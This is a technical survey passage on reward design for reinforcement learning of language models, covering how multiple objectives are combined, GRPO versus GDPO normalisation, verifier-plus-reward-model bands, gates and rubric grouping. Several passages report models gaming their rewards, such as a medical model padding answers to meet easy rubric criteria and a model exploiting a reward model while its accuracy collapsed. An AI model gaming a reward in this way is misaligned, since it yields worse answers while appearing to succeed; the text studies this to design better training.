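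Protected rewards can still speed up learning by moving the signal to earlier tokens. *Length Value Model* (2026) proposes doing this with a potential based on predicted length. This works only if the trainer credits tokens separately, because the added reward sums to the same total for every complete answer to a prompt. The potential also has to stay fixed while the policy trains. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone is safer than one the policy can collect repeatedly, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that even a one-time bonus can change which attempts earn the most reward.

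### When dense objectives crowd out sparse ones

With several objectives, smoothing only some of the rewards can make the other objectives harder to learn. Suppose two properties have separate pass-fail rewards, and the policy's mean is at the threshold for the first and four standard deviations below it for the second. The slope of the expected reward is then about 3,000 times as steep for the first property as for the second. If improving one makes the other slightly worse, training will almost always improve the first at the expense of the second. Smoothing both rewards with e = 2s reduces the ratio of the slopes to about 5, while smoothing only the first would leave it above 1,000.

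van der Knaap, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, studied this imbalance in simulated robots with several objectives. They withheld one objective's reward until the end of each episode, while the others paid out at every step. Their method trains a network to predict the missing step-by-step rewards, and also encourages the robot to treat mirror-image situations alike. It more than doubled the hypervolume, a measure of how good a range of trade-offs the policies achieve, compared with training on the delayed reward. It also beat training on the true step-by-step rewards by up to 32%. Filling in the missing rewards can't easily explain that second gain, so the mirror symmetry probably accounts for part of the improvement.

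Another way to prevent crowding out is to introduce the objectives one after the other. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems in two stages. In the first, whenever fewer than half the attempts at a problem succeeded, the trainer switched to a version with sub-questions. The model then earned credit for each correct sub-answer only if all the earlier ones were correct. Average accuracy reached 65.9%, compared with 55.8% for ordinary GRPO with the same total optimizer budget. The second stage rewarded clear and concise reasoning in correct answers, which shortened responses by about 16% and left accuracy at 66.4%.

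The first stage resembles a reward whose width shrinks as the model improves, since each problem returns to the pass-fail reward once the model solves it often enough. But the sub-questions also guide the model towards a solution, so the ten-point gain doesn't come from the reward alone. Liu and colleagues kept the stages separate because they expected the quality reward to interfere until the model had produced enough correct answers to compare.

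## Combining several rewards and putting them on one scale

With several objectives, the trainer has to turn each output's scores into a single advantage. This requires a rule for combining the scores and a decision about how much a difference on one objective counts relative to a difference on another.

### Rules for joining scores

Suppose each answer in the running example has four scores between 0 and 1, f₁ to f₄, for correctness, length, format and content. The slope of the combined reward with respect to one score measures how much the reward increases when that score rises slightly.

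| Rule | Slope for score i | What the policy can trade away | With pass-fail scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Its weight, wᵢ | Any objective, at a fixed exchange rate | Partial credit |
| Product | Product of the other scores | Half of one score for a doubling of another | All-or-nothing |
| Geometric mean, M | M / (4fᵢ) | The same as the product | All-or-nothing |
| Minimum | 1 for the lowest score, 0 for the rest | Anything above the lowest score | All-or-nothing |
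| Thresholded priority order | All of it goes to the most important unmet objective | Less important objectives, and anything above a threshold | Signal depends on the most important unmet constraint |

Two answers can have the same average score but different individual scores. Answer A scores 0.75 on everything, while answer B scores 1 for correctness and length, 0.9 for format and 0.1 for content.

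| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Slope for B's score of 0.1 | Slope for B's scores of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Product | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Geometric mean | 0.75 | 0.55 | 1.37 | 0.14 |
| Minimum | 0.75 | 0.10 | 1 | 0 |

The product and the geometric mean always rank outputs in the same order, but they can rank policies differently by expected reward. A policy that always scores 0.5 on all four objectives has an expected product of 0.06 and an expected geometric mean of 0.5. A policy that scores 1 on every objective 10% of the time and 0 otherwise gets 0.1 under both rules. The product therefore ranks occasional full passes above consistent middling scores, and the geometric mean does the reverse. If the scores are probabilities with independent errors, the product is also the probability of passing every objective, as in the molecular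 design work.

El Mabsout, Abdelgawad and Mancuso, in *Closing the intent-to-behavior gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic*, place the average, the geometric mean and the minimum in one family, the power means:

μₚ = ((f₁ᵖ + … + f_Kᵖ) / K)^(1/p).

Setting p = 1 gives the average. As p falls to 0 the formula approaches the geometric mean, and as p falls without limit it approaches the minimum. The slope for score i is (1/K)(μₚ/fᵢ)^(1−p), so a lower p puts more relative weight on improving the weakest score.

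A joined score also guarantees a floor under every objective. With four objectives and a joined score of 0.75, the lowest score could be 0 under the average. It must be at least 0.32 under the geometric mean, 0.49 with p = −2 and 0.75 under the minimum. (El Mabsout and colleagues give a floor of 0.38 for two objectives, p = −2 and a joined score of 0.9, but their own formula gives 0.825.)

Summing rewards works badly when objectives compete. In one of El Mabsout and colleagues' toy problems, effort on either objective reduces the score on the other. At the strongest level of competition, splitting effort evenly gives 0.25 on each objective, while putting all effort into one gives 1 on that objective and 0 on the other. The second option has the higher sum, so a policy that maximises the sum abandons one objective. The geometric mean and the minimum are both higher for the even split.

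The stricter rules make the reward sparse again, because a single score of 0 makes the product, the geometric mean and the minimum all 0. El Mabsout and colleagues' priority offset can prevent this by replacing a score f with (f + δ)/(1 + δ), so with δ = 0.5 a score of 0 becomes 1/3. If length has this offset, an otherwise perfect answer that fails the length check has a geometric mean of 0.76 instead of 0. Objectives without an offset can still make the whole reward 0, which gives them priority.

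The method combines the long-run expected scores of a simulated robot's actions, not the scores of individual outputs. When every output has to be usable, the designer should apply the same combining rule to each one separately.

### Thresholded priority order

*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) studies a rule that needs no exchange rates between objectives. The designer ranks the objectives by importance and gives each one except the last a threshold. The rule caps the two candidates' scores at these thresholds, then compares them on the most important objective. A less important objective counts only when the candidates tie on all the more important ones.

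This rule's ranking of answers A and B depends on the thresholds. If correctness comes first with a threshold of 0.8, B wins, since its capped score is 0.8 and A's is 0.75. If the first three thresholds are all 0.7, the answers tie on correctness, length and format, and A wins on content by 0.75 to 0.1.

A weighted sum of pass-fail scores can reproduce a strict priority order. With four constraints, weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 make each constraint worth more than all the less important ones together. No fixed weights can do this for continuous scores, because any gain on an unmet objective, however small, must outweigh any loss on less important ones.

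Training on such an order is difficult. Tercan and Prabhu show that existing versions based on Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action, lack its usual guarantees and often fail. They commonly fail when the main objective is to reach a goal and the others depend on the route taken. Tercan and Prabhu's alternative follows the gradient of the most important unmet objective, adjusted so that the update doesn't reduce the objectives above it. If that unmet objective is a pass-fail test the policy almost never passes, sampled gradients will usually be zero, and training can't move on to the less important objectives until the policy meets this one.

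### Why summing first hides differences

Most language-model training combines rewards in a weighted sum, and GRPO then normalises the total within each group. Liu and colleagues, who introduced GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization) in January 2026, use an example with two pass-fail rewards and two rollouts to show what information this loses.

Each rollout's total reward is 0, 1 or 2, the number of constraints it meets. Whenever the two totals differ, GRPO gives the better rollout an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1. If the worse rollout meets neither constraint, the better one therefore gets +1 whether it meets one constraint or both.

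GDPO normalises each reward separately, then adds the results:

| Totals | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages before batch rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −1, +1 | −1, +1 |
| 0 and 2 | −1, +1 | −2, +2 |
| 1 and 2 | −1, +1 | −1, +1 |
| Equal | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

(The paper's figures are 0.71 and 1.41 because it uses the sample standard deviation.)

The last step divides every advantage by the standard deviation over the whole batch, so that adding rewards doesn't make the updates larger. The formula also subtracts the batch mean, but that is already zero. Without this step, some of Liu and colleagues' runs failed to converge.

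Normalising each reward separately can also distinguish outputs with equal totals, though less often than Liu and colleagues suggest. They say that GDPO produces non-zero advantages for three rollouts when two meet only the first constraint and one meets only the second. With equal weights, the summed advantages are all zero, because those from the first reward are +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41, and those from the second are the same numbers with opposite signs.

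Under GDPO, two rollouts that meet different constraints but have equal totals get different advantages only when the two rewards have different standard deviations within the group. Pass rates of 2/3 and 1/3 give the same standard deviation, but 1/2 and 1/4 do not. Suppose two of four rollouts meet only the first constraint, one meets only the second, and one meets neither. GRPO gives the first three +0.58 each. GDPO gives +0.42 to the two that met the first constraint and +0.73 to the one that met the second. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) proves that summing also hides differences between continuous rewards, such as those for the accuracy and completeness of an image caption.

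Summing also lets the most variable reward dominate. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the GRPO advantage are 0.20 and 0.98. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by normalising each reward separately, as GDPO later did, which makes both correlations 0.71.

The effect appeared in models trained to translate English into easily readable Japanese. With summed rewards, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. One of its outputs was in English but still scored 0.99 for readability. GPT-4o-mini chose the trained model over the original only 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% for the model trained with separate normalisation.

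### Liu and colleagues' experiments

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on tool calling, with one reward for correct format and another for correct tool calls. They trained for 100 steps with four rollouts per question and repeated each run five times.

| Model | Method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| 1.5B | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
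| 1.5B | GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5B | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3B | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3B | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

Without the division, totals of 1 and 2 produce different advantages, but the model still never learned the format. This may be partly because the correctness reward had six times the range of the format reward. That mismatch also makes it hard to tell how much of GDPO's gain came from separating reward combinations and how much from putting the two rewards on one scale. A run that summed rewards of equal spread would have helped to settle this.

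The mathematics experiments used one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens, each either 0 or 1. Three models were trained for up to 500 steps with 16 rollouts per problem. The table gives results on AIME, the hardest test set.

| Model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Over the limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
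| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Over the limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Accuracy | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| | Over the limit | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Across five test sets and three models, GDPO had fewer over-length answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons and higher accuracy in ten. The length limit reduced accuracy on AIME, and neither method recovered the loss. Part of GDPO's lead with the smallest model comes from a GRPO run that started to deteriorate after about 400 steps.

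The 7-billion-parameter model then trained on programming problems with one reward for the fraction of tests passed and another for programs that passed every test and stayed within a length limit. Averaged over four benchmarks, GDPO passed 63.4% of tests and GRPO 60.9%, and both exceeded the length limit in about 12% of answers. With a third reward for running without errors, both methods passed about 62% of tests, but GDPO had fewer answers over the limit (12.1% against 15.5%) and fewer programs with errors (12.8% against 14.2%).

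### The cost of treating every reward alike

Normalising each constraint's reward separately gives the constraint full-sized advantages even when the policy almost always meets it. If seven of eight rollouts meet a constraint, the one that fails gets an advantage of −2.65 for that constraint, however minor it is.

Suppose four of eight answers are correct, and one of the correct answers is the only one with bad formatting.

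| Answer | Number | Summed, then normalised | Normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, good format | 3 | +1.29 | +1.38 |
| Correct, bad format | 1 | −0.77 | −1.65 |
| Wrong, good format | 4 | −0.77 | −0.62 |

GDPO gives the correct answer a negative advantage more than twice as large as that of the wrong answers. The format reward's weight would have to be below 0.66 for the correct answer to have a higher advantage than the wrong ones, and below 0.38 for that advantage to be positive.

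*The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) describes the same pattern with a single pass-fail reward. As accuracy rises, the few remaining failures receive larger penalties, which can make the updates unstable. Measurement errors make this worse. If a format checker wrongly rejects 2% of good answers, 15% of groups of eight good answers will contain at least one false failure. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the noise in a normalised update is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward.

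These penalties are large but rare, so their average effect is milder. For a constraint with pass rate q, the average update is the gradient of q times a multiplier, which is the average standard deviation of the group divided by q(1 − q). In groups of eight, the multiplier is about 1.9 when q is 50% and approaches 2.65 as q nears 0 or 100%. A constraint that the policy almost always meets thus gets at most 1.4 times the average weight of one that it meets half the time. In groups of 64, this ratio can reach 4, so the imbalance grows with group size.

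### Lower weights and a conditioned length reward

A designer who cares more about correctness can lower the weight on length, but a moderate reduction may have little effect. Liu and colleagues tested this with the 7-billion-parameter maths model, keeping the weight on correctness at 1. Reducing the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-length AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only when the weight was reduced to 0.25.

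Their explanation is that a model pursues an easy reward first unless its weight is small enough to offset the difference in difficulty. The arithmetic of GDPO fits this. Suppose half the answers in a group of 16 are correct, and only one answer, a correct one, is over the length limit. If the length reward has weight w, that answer's advantage before rescaling is 1 − 3.87w, which is −0.94 at a weight of 0.5 and +0.03 at 0.25. But lower weights also had little effect with summed rewards, where the same answer's advantage becomes positive once the weight falls below about 0.53, so this can't be the whole explanation.

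Changing the reward itself worked better. The conditioned length reward is 1 only if the answer is both short enough and correct, so a short wrong answer gets 0. The table shows the AIME results for the same model, which scored 55.4% before training.

| Method | Length reward | Accuracy | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | For any short answer | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO | For short correct answers | 53.3% | 29.2% |
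| GDPO | For any short answer | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO | For short correct answers | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With GDPO, conditioning raised average accuracy over the five test sets from 68.9% to 70.3%, but the share of over-length answers also rose, from 0.2% to 4.9%. Lowering the length weight now steadily weakened the length constraint, as a designer would expect.

Accuracy here counts correct answers of any length, so the table doesn't give the full-pass rate, which is the share of answers that are both correct and within the length limit. For GDPO on AIME, that rate must be between 52.9% and 53.1% with the original length reward, but it could be from 45.4% to 57.7% with the conditioned reward. The change clearly helps someone who puts correctness first, but it may not help someone who also needs answers to stay within the limit.

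The condition matters most on hard problems. *LightningRL* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained a model for both accuracy and decoding speed, normalising the two rewards separately. This produced fewer ties and steadier training than summing the rewards. But when every answer in a group was wrong, speed alone determined the update, which often led to fast, wrong answers. *LightningRL* therefore discards any group without a correct answer.

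### Later tests of GDPO

Other teams have used GDPO as a baseline, with mixed results. *DVAO* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested it on maths with a length limit and on tool use. *GD²PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) repeated tool-calling runs five times with two and three rewards. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) combined seven rewards for code, and *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a maths model to be correct and brief. The table shows accuracy after training, with results for different model sizes in order.

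| Source | Task | Model sizes | Summed rewards | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DVAO* | Maths | 4B, 8B | 39.0%, 46.3% | 13.4%, 14.7% |
| *DVAO* | Tool use | 3B, 7B | 51.0%, 58.4% | 52.7%, 60.1% |
| *GD²PO* | Tool calling, two rewards | 1.5B, 3B, 8B | 51.5%, 61.2%, 57.1% | 50.9%, 61.6%, 55.4% |
| *GD²PO* | Tool calling, three rewards | 1.5B, 3B, 8B | 47.8%, 60.4%, 56.9% | 55.3%, 60.5%, 60.7% |
| *CorrGRPO* | Code, seven rewards | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B | 26.0%, 35.6%, 43.3%, 47.3% | 26.0%, 35.4%, 43.4%, 48.9% |
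| *Learn What's Left* | Maths | 7B | 33.2% | 42.6% |

GDPO led in nine of the 15 comparisons, though by less than half a point in three of them. The main exception is the maths results in *DVAO*, where GDPO kept about 98% or more of answers within the limit but left both models far less accurate than before training. Jiang and colleagues also tested separate normalisation without the batch rescaling, and it scored 38.8% and 45.4%, almost as well as summing. This suggests that the rescaling, or how they implemented it, caused the failure.

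One possible cause is that the rescaling enlarges the remaining advantages when most groups have zero variance. If only one group in ten has nonzero variance, dividing by the batch's standard deviation makes that group's advantages about three times as large. Jiang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and Liu and colleagues found that the same step made training more stable.

Verma also had no success with separate normalisation. None of the four variants, the first with five rewards, beat Verma's baseline, which gave the other rewards only when the answer was correct. One run crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory, so this is weak evidence against the method.

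One proposed replacement, from Wang and colleagues, reduces a reward's weight as its average nears the maximum. If s is the average as a fraction of the possible range, they multiply the weight by (1 − s)^γ. With γ = 0.75, a constraint met by seven answers in eight across the batch keeps 21% of its weight, which cuts the penalty for failing it from −2.65 to −0.56. In their maths test, the method scored 49.9% and GDPO scored 42.6%, but the method's answers averaged 856 tokens, compared with 487 for GDPO. A reward that can't reach its nominal maximum, for instance because the check is faulty, would keep too much weight.

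*GD²PO* targets rollouts whose advantages on different rewards have opposite signs and so partly cancel. Its stricter version drops all such rollouts from the update. With two rewards, this version was 1.3 to 1.7 points more accurate than the better of GRPO and GDPO, though the standard deviations across its runs were 1.6 to 5.0 points. This filtering is a problem when near misses matter, because an answer that meets three constraints and misses the fourth has mixed signs, and is dropped, whenever the group varies on all four.

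*DVAO* and *CorrGRPO* both go back to summing. *DVAO* weights each normalised reward by its standard deviation, which cancels the earlier division and gives

Aᵢ = (total reward of rollout i − group mean) / (weighted sum of the rewards' standard deviations).

*CorrGRPO* keeps the same numerator and divides by the square root of the sum of all the correlations between rewards, including each reward's correlation with itself. In both methods, two outputs with equal totals get equal advantages, which is the problem GDPO was designed to fix. The methods change only how much each group counts in the update. Even so, *DVAO* was more accurate than GDPO in all four of its own comparisons, and *CorrGRPO* had a higher average than GDPO in all four of its own.

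Those results suggest that the scale of the updates can matter more than distinguishing reward combinations with the same total. However, each team tested its own method, and the rankings don't hold across tests. DVAO scored 40.0% in Wang and colleagues' test, below GDPO. Before choosing a method, a designer can check for scale problems by logging each reward's standard deviation within groups and computing the advantage of an answer that is correct but fails one minor constraint.

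## Using a pass-fail test and a graded score together

A designer can also combine the all-or-nothing test with a graded score for the same constraints, so that full passes score highest and failures still differ from one another. The simplest version is a weighted mix:

R = (1 − g) × c₁c₂c₃c₄ + g × (c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄) / 4.

*TRACE* (2026), a method for training agents on specific capabilities, recommends this form because the second term keeps some signal when one component is zero. A full pass scores 1 and a near miss scores 0.75g. But in *AdvancedIF*, an equal mix did no better than partial credit alone.

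The share g also affects how policies rank. A policy that always meets exactly three constraints averages 0.75g, so any policy with a full-pass rate above 0.75g scores higher. With g = 0.2, that threshold is 15%. But under GRPO, g has no effect in a group without a full pass, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it.

### Separate bands for passes and failures

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) introduces HERO, a method that gives passes and failures separate ranges of reward. A rule-based verifier first checks whether a maths answer is correct. A reward model, trained to predict answer quality, then grades the answers within each range.

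For each verdict, the trainer rescales the reward model's scores so that u is 0 for the lowest-rated answer in the group with that verdict and 1 for the highest. The reward is

−α + 2αu if the verifier rejects the answer,

1 − β + 2βu if the verifier accepts it.

Failures therefore score between −α and α, and passes between 1 − β and 1 + β. The ranges don't overlap if α + β < 1. Tao and colleagues set both α and β to 0.05 for problems with easily checked answers and to 0.1 for the rest.

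Grading the failures is useful partly because verifiers reject many correct answers. On 750 answers to problems that are hard to check, three rule-based verifiers accepted 10.1%, 38.6% and 68.4% of the correct answers and at most 1.6% of the wrong ones. At its most lenient threshold, the reward model accepted 91.7% of the correct answers but also 46.4% of the wrong ones. HERO can use the reward model to rank a wrongly rejected answer above other failures, while the bands limit the harm from the reward model's mistakes.

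The table shows average scores for a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Base, after training with each reward.

| Training problems | Test problems | Reward model only | Verifier only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easy to check | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 |
| Easy to check | Hard to check | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | Easy to check | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 |
| Hard to check | Hard to check | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
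| Mixed | Easy to check | 55.1 | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| Mixed | Hard to check | 54.0 | 58.9 | 64.1 |

HERO's best result on hard-to-check tests, 66.3, came from training on easy-to-check problems. Giving credit to correct answers that a faulty verifier rejected is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain. With a second base model, HERO led the better alternative on these tests by less, 2.3 to 3.7 points.

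The separate bands seem to matter. On one hard-to-check test of 250 problems, HERO scored 73.2% and the verifier alone scored 61.0%. Three weighted sums of the verifier's verdict and the reward model's score reached 60.2% to 61.4%. Grading the failed answers also helped more than grading the passing ones.

The reward model was unsafe to use without a verifier. When Tao and colleagues trained with it alone on hard-to-check problems, the average reward rose from below 5 to over 30 in the first 100 steps, but accuracy on a standard maths test fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, and to almost zero by step 150.

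### How wide the bands should be

The effect of a band's width depends on whether the trainer divides advantages by the group's standard deviation. Tao and colleagues don't state whether they did this, but they trained with GRPO in the verl library, whose published code does it by default.

Suppose the reward model rates one failure in a group of eight well above the other failures, which it rates equally. The table gives the advantages after division for three band widths, with α = β.

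| Output | α = 0.05 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One pass in the group** | | | |
| The pass | +2.63 | +1.97 | +1.51 |
| Best-rated failure | −0.11 | +1.46 | +1.93 |
| Each other failure | −0.42 | −0.57 | −0.57 |
| **No pass in the group** | | | |
| Best-rated failure | +2.65 | +2.65 | +2.65 |
| Each other failure | −0.38 | −0.38 | −0.38 |

A narrow band works as intended only if the group contains a pass. Otherwise its width makes no difference, and the best-rated failure gets as large an advantage as a lone pass would under the all-or-nothing reward. Without the division, that failure's advantage at α = 0.05 would be 0.09, compared with 0.86 for the pass in the group that has one.

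Rescaling adds to the problem by stretching even tiny differences between the reward model's scores to fill the band. To limit this, HERO multiplies all the rewards for a prompt by a weight that is smaller when the reward model's scores are close together. Dividing by the standard deviation would cancel that weight too.

Tao and colleagues report that the weight raised accuracy from 69.4% to 73.2% on the 250-problem test and from 60.8% to 62.0% on the easy-to-check tests. If their trainer divided by the standard deviation, these gains must be noise. They could be, since the larger gain is about ten problems.

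*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains coding agents with a similar design but adds a dead zone around the neutral score. The model compares attempts that had the same test result, and an attempt gets a bonus or penalty only if its score falls outside this zone. A group of failures with no clear differences then produces no update. But the method measures each remaining score against the average of the remaining scores. If at least two of them differ, division would still scale their bonuses and penalties up to full size.

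Bands can be too wide even when they don't overlap. At α = 0.4, the pass still scores higher than every failure, but training also strongly reinforces the best-rated failure. In this example, that failure has a positive advantage whenever α is above 1/14, or about 0.07. At α = 0.6, the bands overlap, and that failure gets a larger advantage than the pass.

In Tao and colleagues' experiments, a band width of 0.05 worked best for easily checked problems, where wider bands added noise. Widths of 0.1 or 0.2 helped on mixed problems, where the verifier rejected more answers and the reward model's scores could add more useful information.

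### Gates on essential criteria

A gate pays the graded part of a reward only when some condition holds. The length reward that counted only for correct answers was one example. In the running example, a gate on correctness gives

R = c₁ × (1 + c₂ + c₃ + c₄) / 4,

where c₁ is correctness. A wrong answer earns nothing, however short and tidy it is, while a correct answer earns 0.25 and another 0.25 for each other constraint it meets.

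Every output that fails the gate scores 0, so a gate can make the reward sparse again. The table shows how often all eight outputs in a group fail, which leaves the group with no training signal.

| Constraints in the gate | Chance that all eight outputs score 0 |
|---|---|
| One, met 50% of the time | 0.4% |
| Two, each met 50% of the time | 10% |
| Three, each met 50% of the time | 34% |
| All four, each met 50% of the time | 60% |
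| One, met 5% of the time | 66% |

One hard constraint in the gate can therefore hinder learning more than four moderately hard ones. Before training, a designer should measure how often the starting policy passes the gate, as with an all-or-nothing reward.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a gate to train models that answer questions about images. Their rubrics label each criterion as essential or additional, and the reward is a weighted sum of the criterion scores. The reward drops to 0 if a response scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion, or between 0.5 and 1 on two or more of them. Repetitive text and mixed languages also reduce it to 0.

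Before applying the gate, the trainer rescales each criterion's scores within the group so that small differences count. If every response falls below a set threshold on a criterion, it caps the rescaled scores at 0.5 so that the best failing response can't earn full credit. But a response with a score of 0.5 still passes the gate if it meets the other essential criteria, and it may then be the only one with a reward. Since the method divides by the standard deviation, that response's advantage in a group of eight would be 2.65, the same as for a single response that fully passed.

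Rescaling can also make the gate too strict. Suppose the scores on each of two essential criteria range from 0.90 to 0.99 within a group. A response that scores 0.98 on both falls below 1 after rescaling, so its reward is 0.

Yu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on three datasets and compared their method with a reward based only on checking the final answer. Their method raised the average score over 15 benchmarks from 76.4 to 77.7, from 76.4 to 78.1 and from 77.4 to 78.2. It also added new criteria and rescaled the scores, so these gains can't be attributed to the gate alone. For both rewards, they reported the checkpoint with the best average on the same 15 benchmarks, which probably inflates all the scores.

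A gate can also require an output to avoid a mistake. *V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) mixes a reward for the final answer with weighted partial credit for claims that the image supports. Each rubric can also list pitfalls, such as describing an object that isn't in the image, and a response that makes one of these mistakes loses both kinds of credit. This kind of gate leaves few groups without a training signal if the policy usually avoids the mistake, but a single false alarm by the judge removes the whole reward.

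### Paying for groups of criteria met together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes ProRubric, which applies the all-or-nothing rule within small groups of criteria and adds up the groups' scores. The method is meant to address the failure described earlier, in which a medical model's rubric score rose while its score on physicians' separate criteria fell by about half.

The paper attributes the problem to the weighted sum, which adds a fixed amount to the reward for each criterion met, however hard it is to meet. A reminder to drink water can add as much as a correct decision about whether the patient needs emergency care, so the policy learns to meet the easy criteria. In one answer, the advice to call an ambulance first appeared after 2,165 characters.

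In a repeat of the experiment, the score on the physicians' criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps. The damage wasn't specific to one judge, since two judge models that compared answers without seeing any rubric preferred the untrained model's answers in 66% and 94% of pairs. A strong KL penalty prevented the decline, but only because it stopped the model from learning much.

ProRubric changes the rubric before training starts:

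1. A language model divides the criteria into two to five groups that match the stages of the task. For medical triage, these are ruling out emergencies, working out the cause and deciding where the patient should go.
2. It rewrites each group as one description and adds a failure clause, such as "delaying urgent care", that cancels credit for the whole group.
3. During training, a judge gives one verdict per group. The reward is the total weight of the groups that passed, divided by the total weight of all the groups.

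If the policy meets each constraint independently, the slope of the expected reward with respect to the probability of meeting one constraint is its group's share of the weight times the probability of meeting the rest of the group. Suppose the running example pairs correctness with the absence of forbidden content, and length with format. With half the weight on each pair and a 50% chance of meeting each constraint, every slope is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the same as under partial credit and twice as large as under the all-or-nothing reward. If correctness rises to 90%, the slope for avoiding forbidden content rises to 0.45, because avoiding it now completes the pair more often.

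The researchers also compared three rewards using their edited answers to medical cases, described earlier. The table shows how each edit changed each reward, in points.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Grouped, original wording | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

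Under ProRubric, dropping the key advice and mentioning one more item no longer raises an answer's score, because the two changes roughly cancel. Grouping removed most of the reward for mentioning items, and the failure clauses added a substantial penalty for the unnecessary test.

On the physicians' criteria, ProRubric scored 36.8 against 26.0 for the weighted sum with the 4-billion-parameter model described earlier, and 45.8 against 29.5 with an 8-billion-parameter model. The smaller model's rubric score was also higher with ProRubric, at 35.0 compared with 32.1. The two models' averages over seven benchmarks in medicine, science, writing and dialogue improved by 1.3 and 1.8 points.

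After training with ProRubric, the smaller model still scored well below its untrained score of 54.1. The reward adds up the groups' scores, so extra material can earn more reward, and the trained model's answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training. Merging the groups into one removes the incentive to add material but makes the reward sparse again, as in the earlier test where about two thirds of rollout groups had identical rewards.

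In medicine, a simpler method did as well. The judge read the original criteria together and gave one overall score, and the trained model reached 36.7 on the physicians' criteria. But in science, ProRubric recovered 7.5 points of the loss, while no method that kept the criteria separate or in their original wording recovered more than 3.2. A designer could therefore try a single overall score first and rewrite the rubric only if that falls short.

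### Partial credit first, then the strict reward

Bands, gates and groups use the same reward rule throughout training, while a warm-up schedule starts with partial credit and later switches to the all-or-nothing reward.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tested this with DELTA, a collection of programming problems. One family of puzzles asks for a small program, in a language the researchers invented, that accepts or rejects robots according to the coloured tape they carry. A 4-billion-parameter model solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. Training with three different rewards gave very different results:

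- With the all-or-nothing reward from the start, the model made no progress.
- With the fraction of tests passed as the reward, it improved at first but levelled off after about 100 steps, with a full-pass rate below 0.01%.
- With that fraction first and the all-or-nothing reward afterwards, the full-pass rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then jumped to nearly 100%.

This process can start with very few full passes. Each training step used 768 programs, in groups of 16. At a full-pass rate of 0.01%, one program would pass fully about every 13 steps, and its advantage would be √15, or about 3.87.

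Sun and colleagues chose by hand when to switch from the warm-up to the strict reward. In a run on another puzzle family, they switched after 100 steps. The starting model had a small but non-zero success rate on those puzzles, and the warm-up made learning faster and steadier than using the strict reward throughout.

The running example shows why a warm-up helps most when full passes are extremely rare. The table is for four independent constraints and groups of eight.

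| Rate for each constraint | Full-pass rate | Groups with at least one pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% | 0.08% |
| 30% | 0.81% | 6% |
| 50% | 6.25% | 40% |
| 60% | 13% | 67% |

Raising each rate from 10% to 30% makes groups with a pass about 80 times as common, but raising each from 50% to 60% makes them less than twice as common, and the all-or-nothing reward could have produced that smaller improvement on its own. This is consistent with the earlier two-stage run on ordinary programming problems, which started with partial credit and ended no better than a run that used the all-or-nothing reward throughout.

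A warm-up fails if partial credit leads the model away from full success. In Shang and colleagues' experiments with pairs of constraints, partial credit sometimes taught the model only the easier one, which suggests one way this can happen. In visual Sudoku, *AdaC-GRPO* found that partial credit reinforced answers that satisfied some rules locally but were invalid as a whole.

Switching to the pass-fail reward before any program passes every test is also a mistake. On a harder family of DELTA puzzles, the fraction of tests passed rose a little and then levelled off, while the full-pass rate stayed at zero. If the trainer had switched then, every program would have scored 0, and because these runs had no KL penalty, the policy would have stopped changing.

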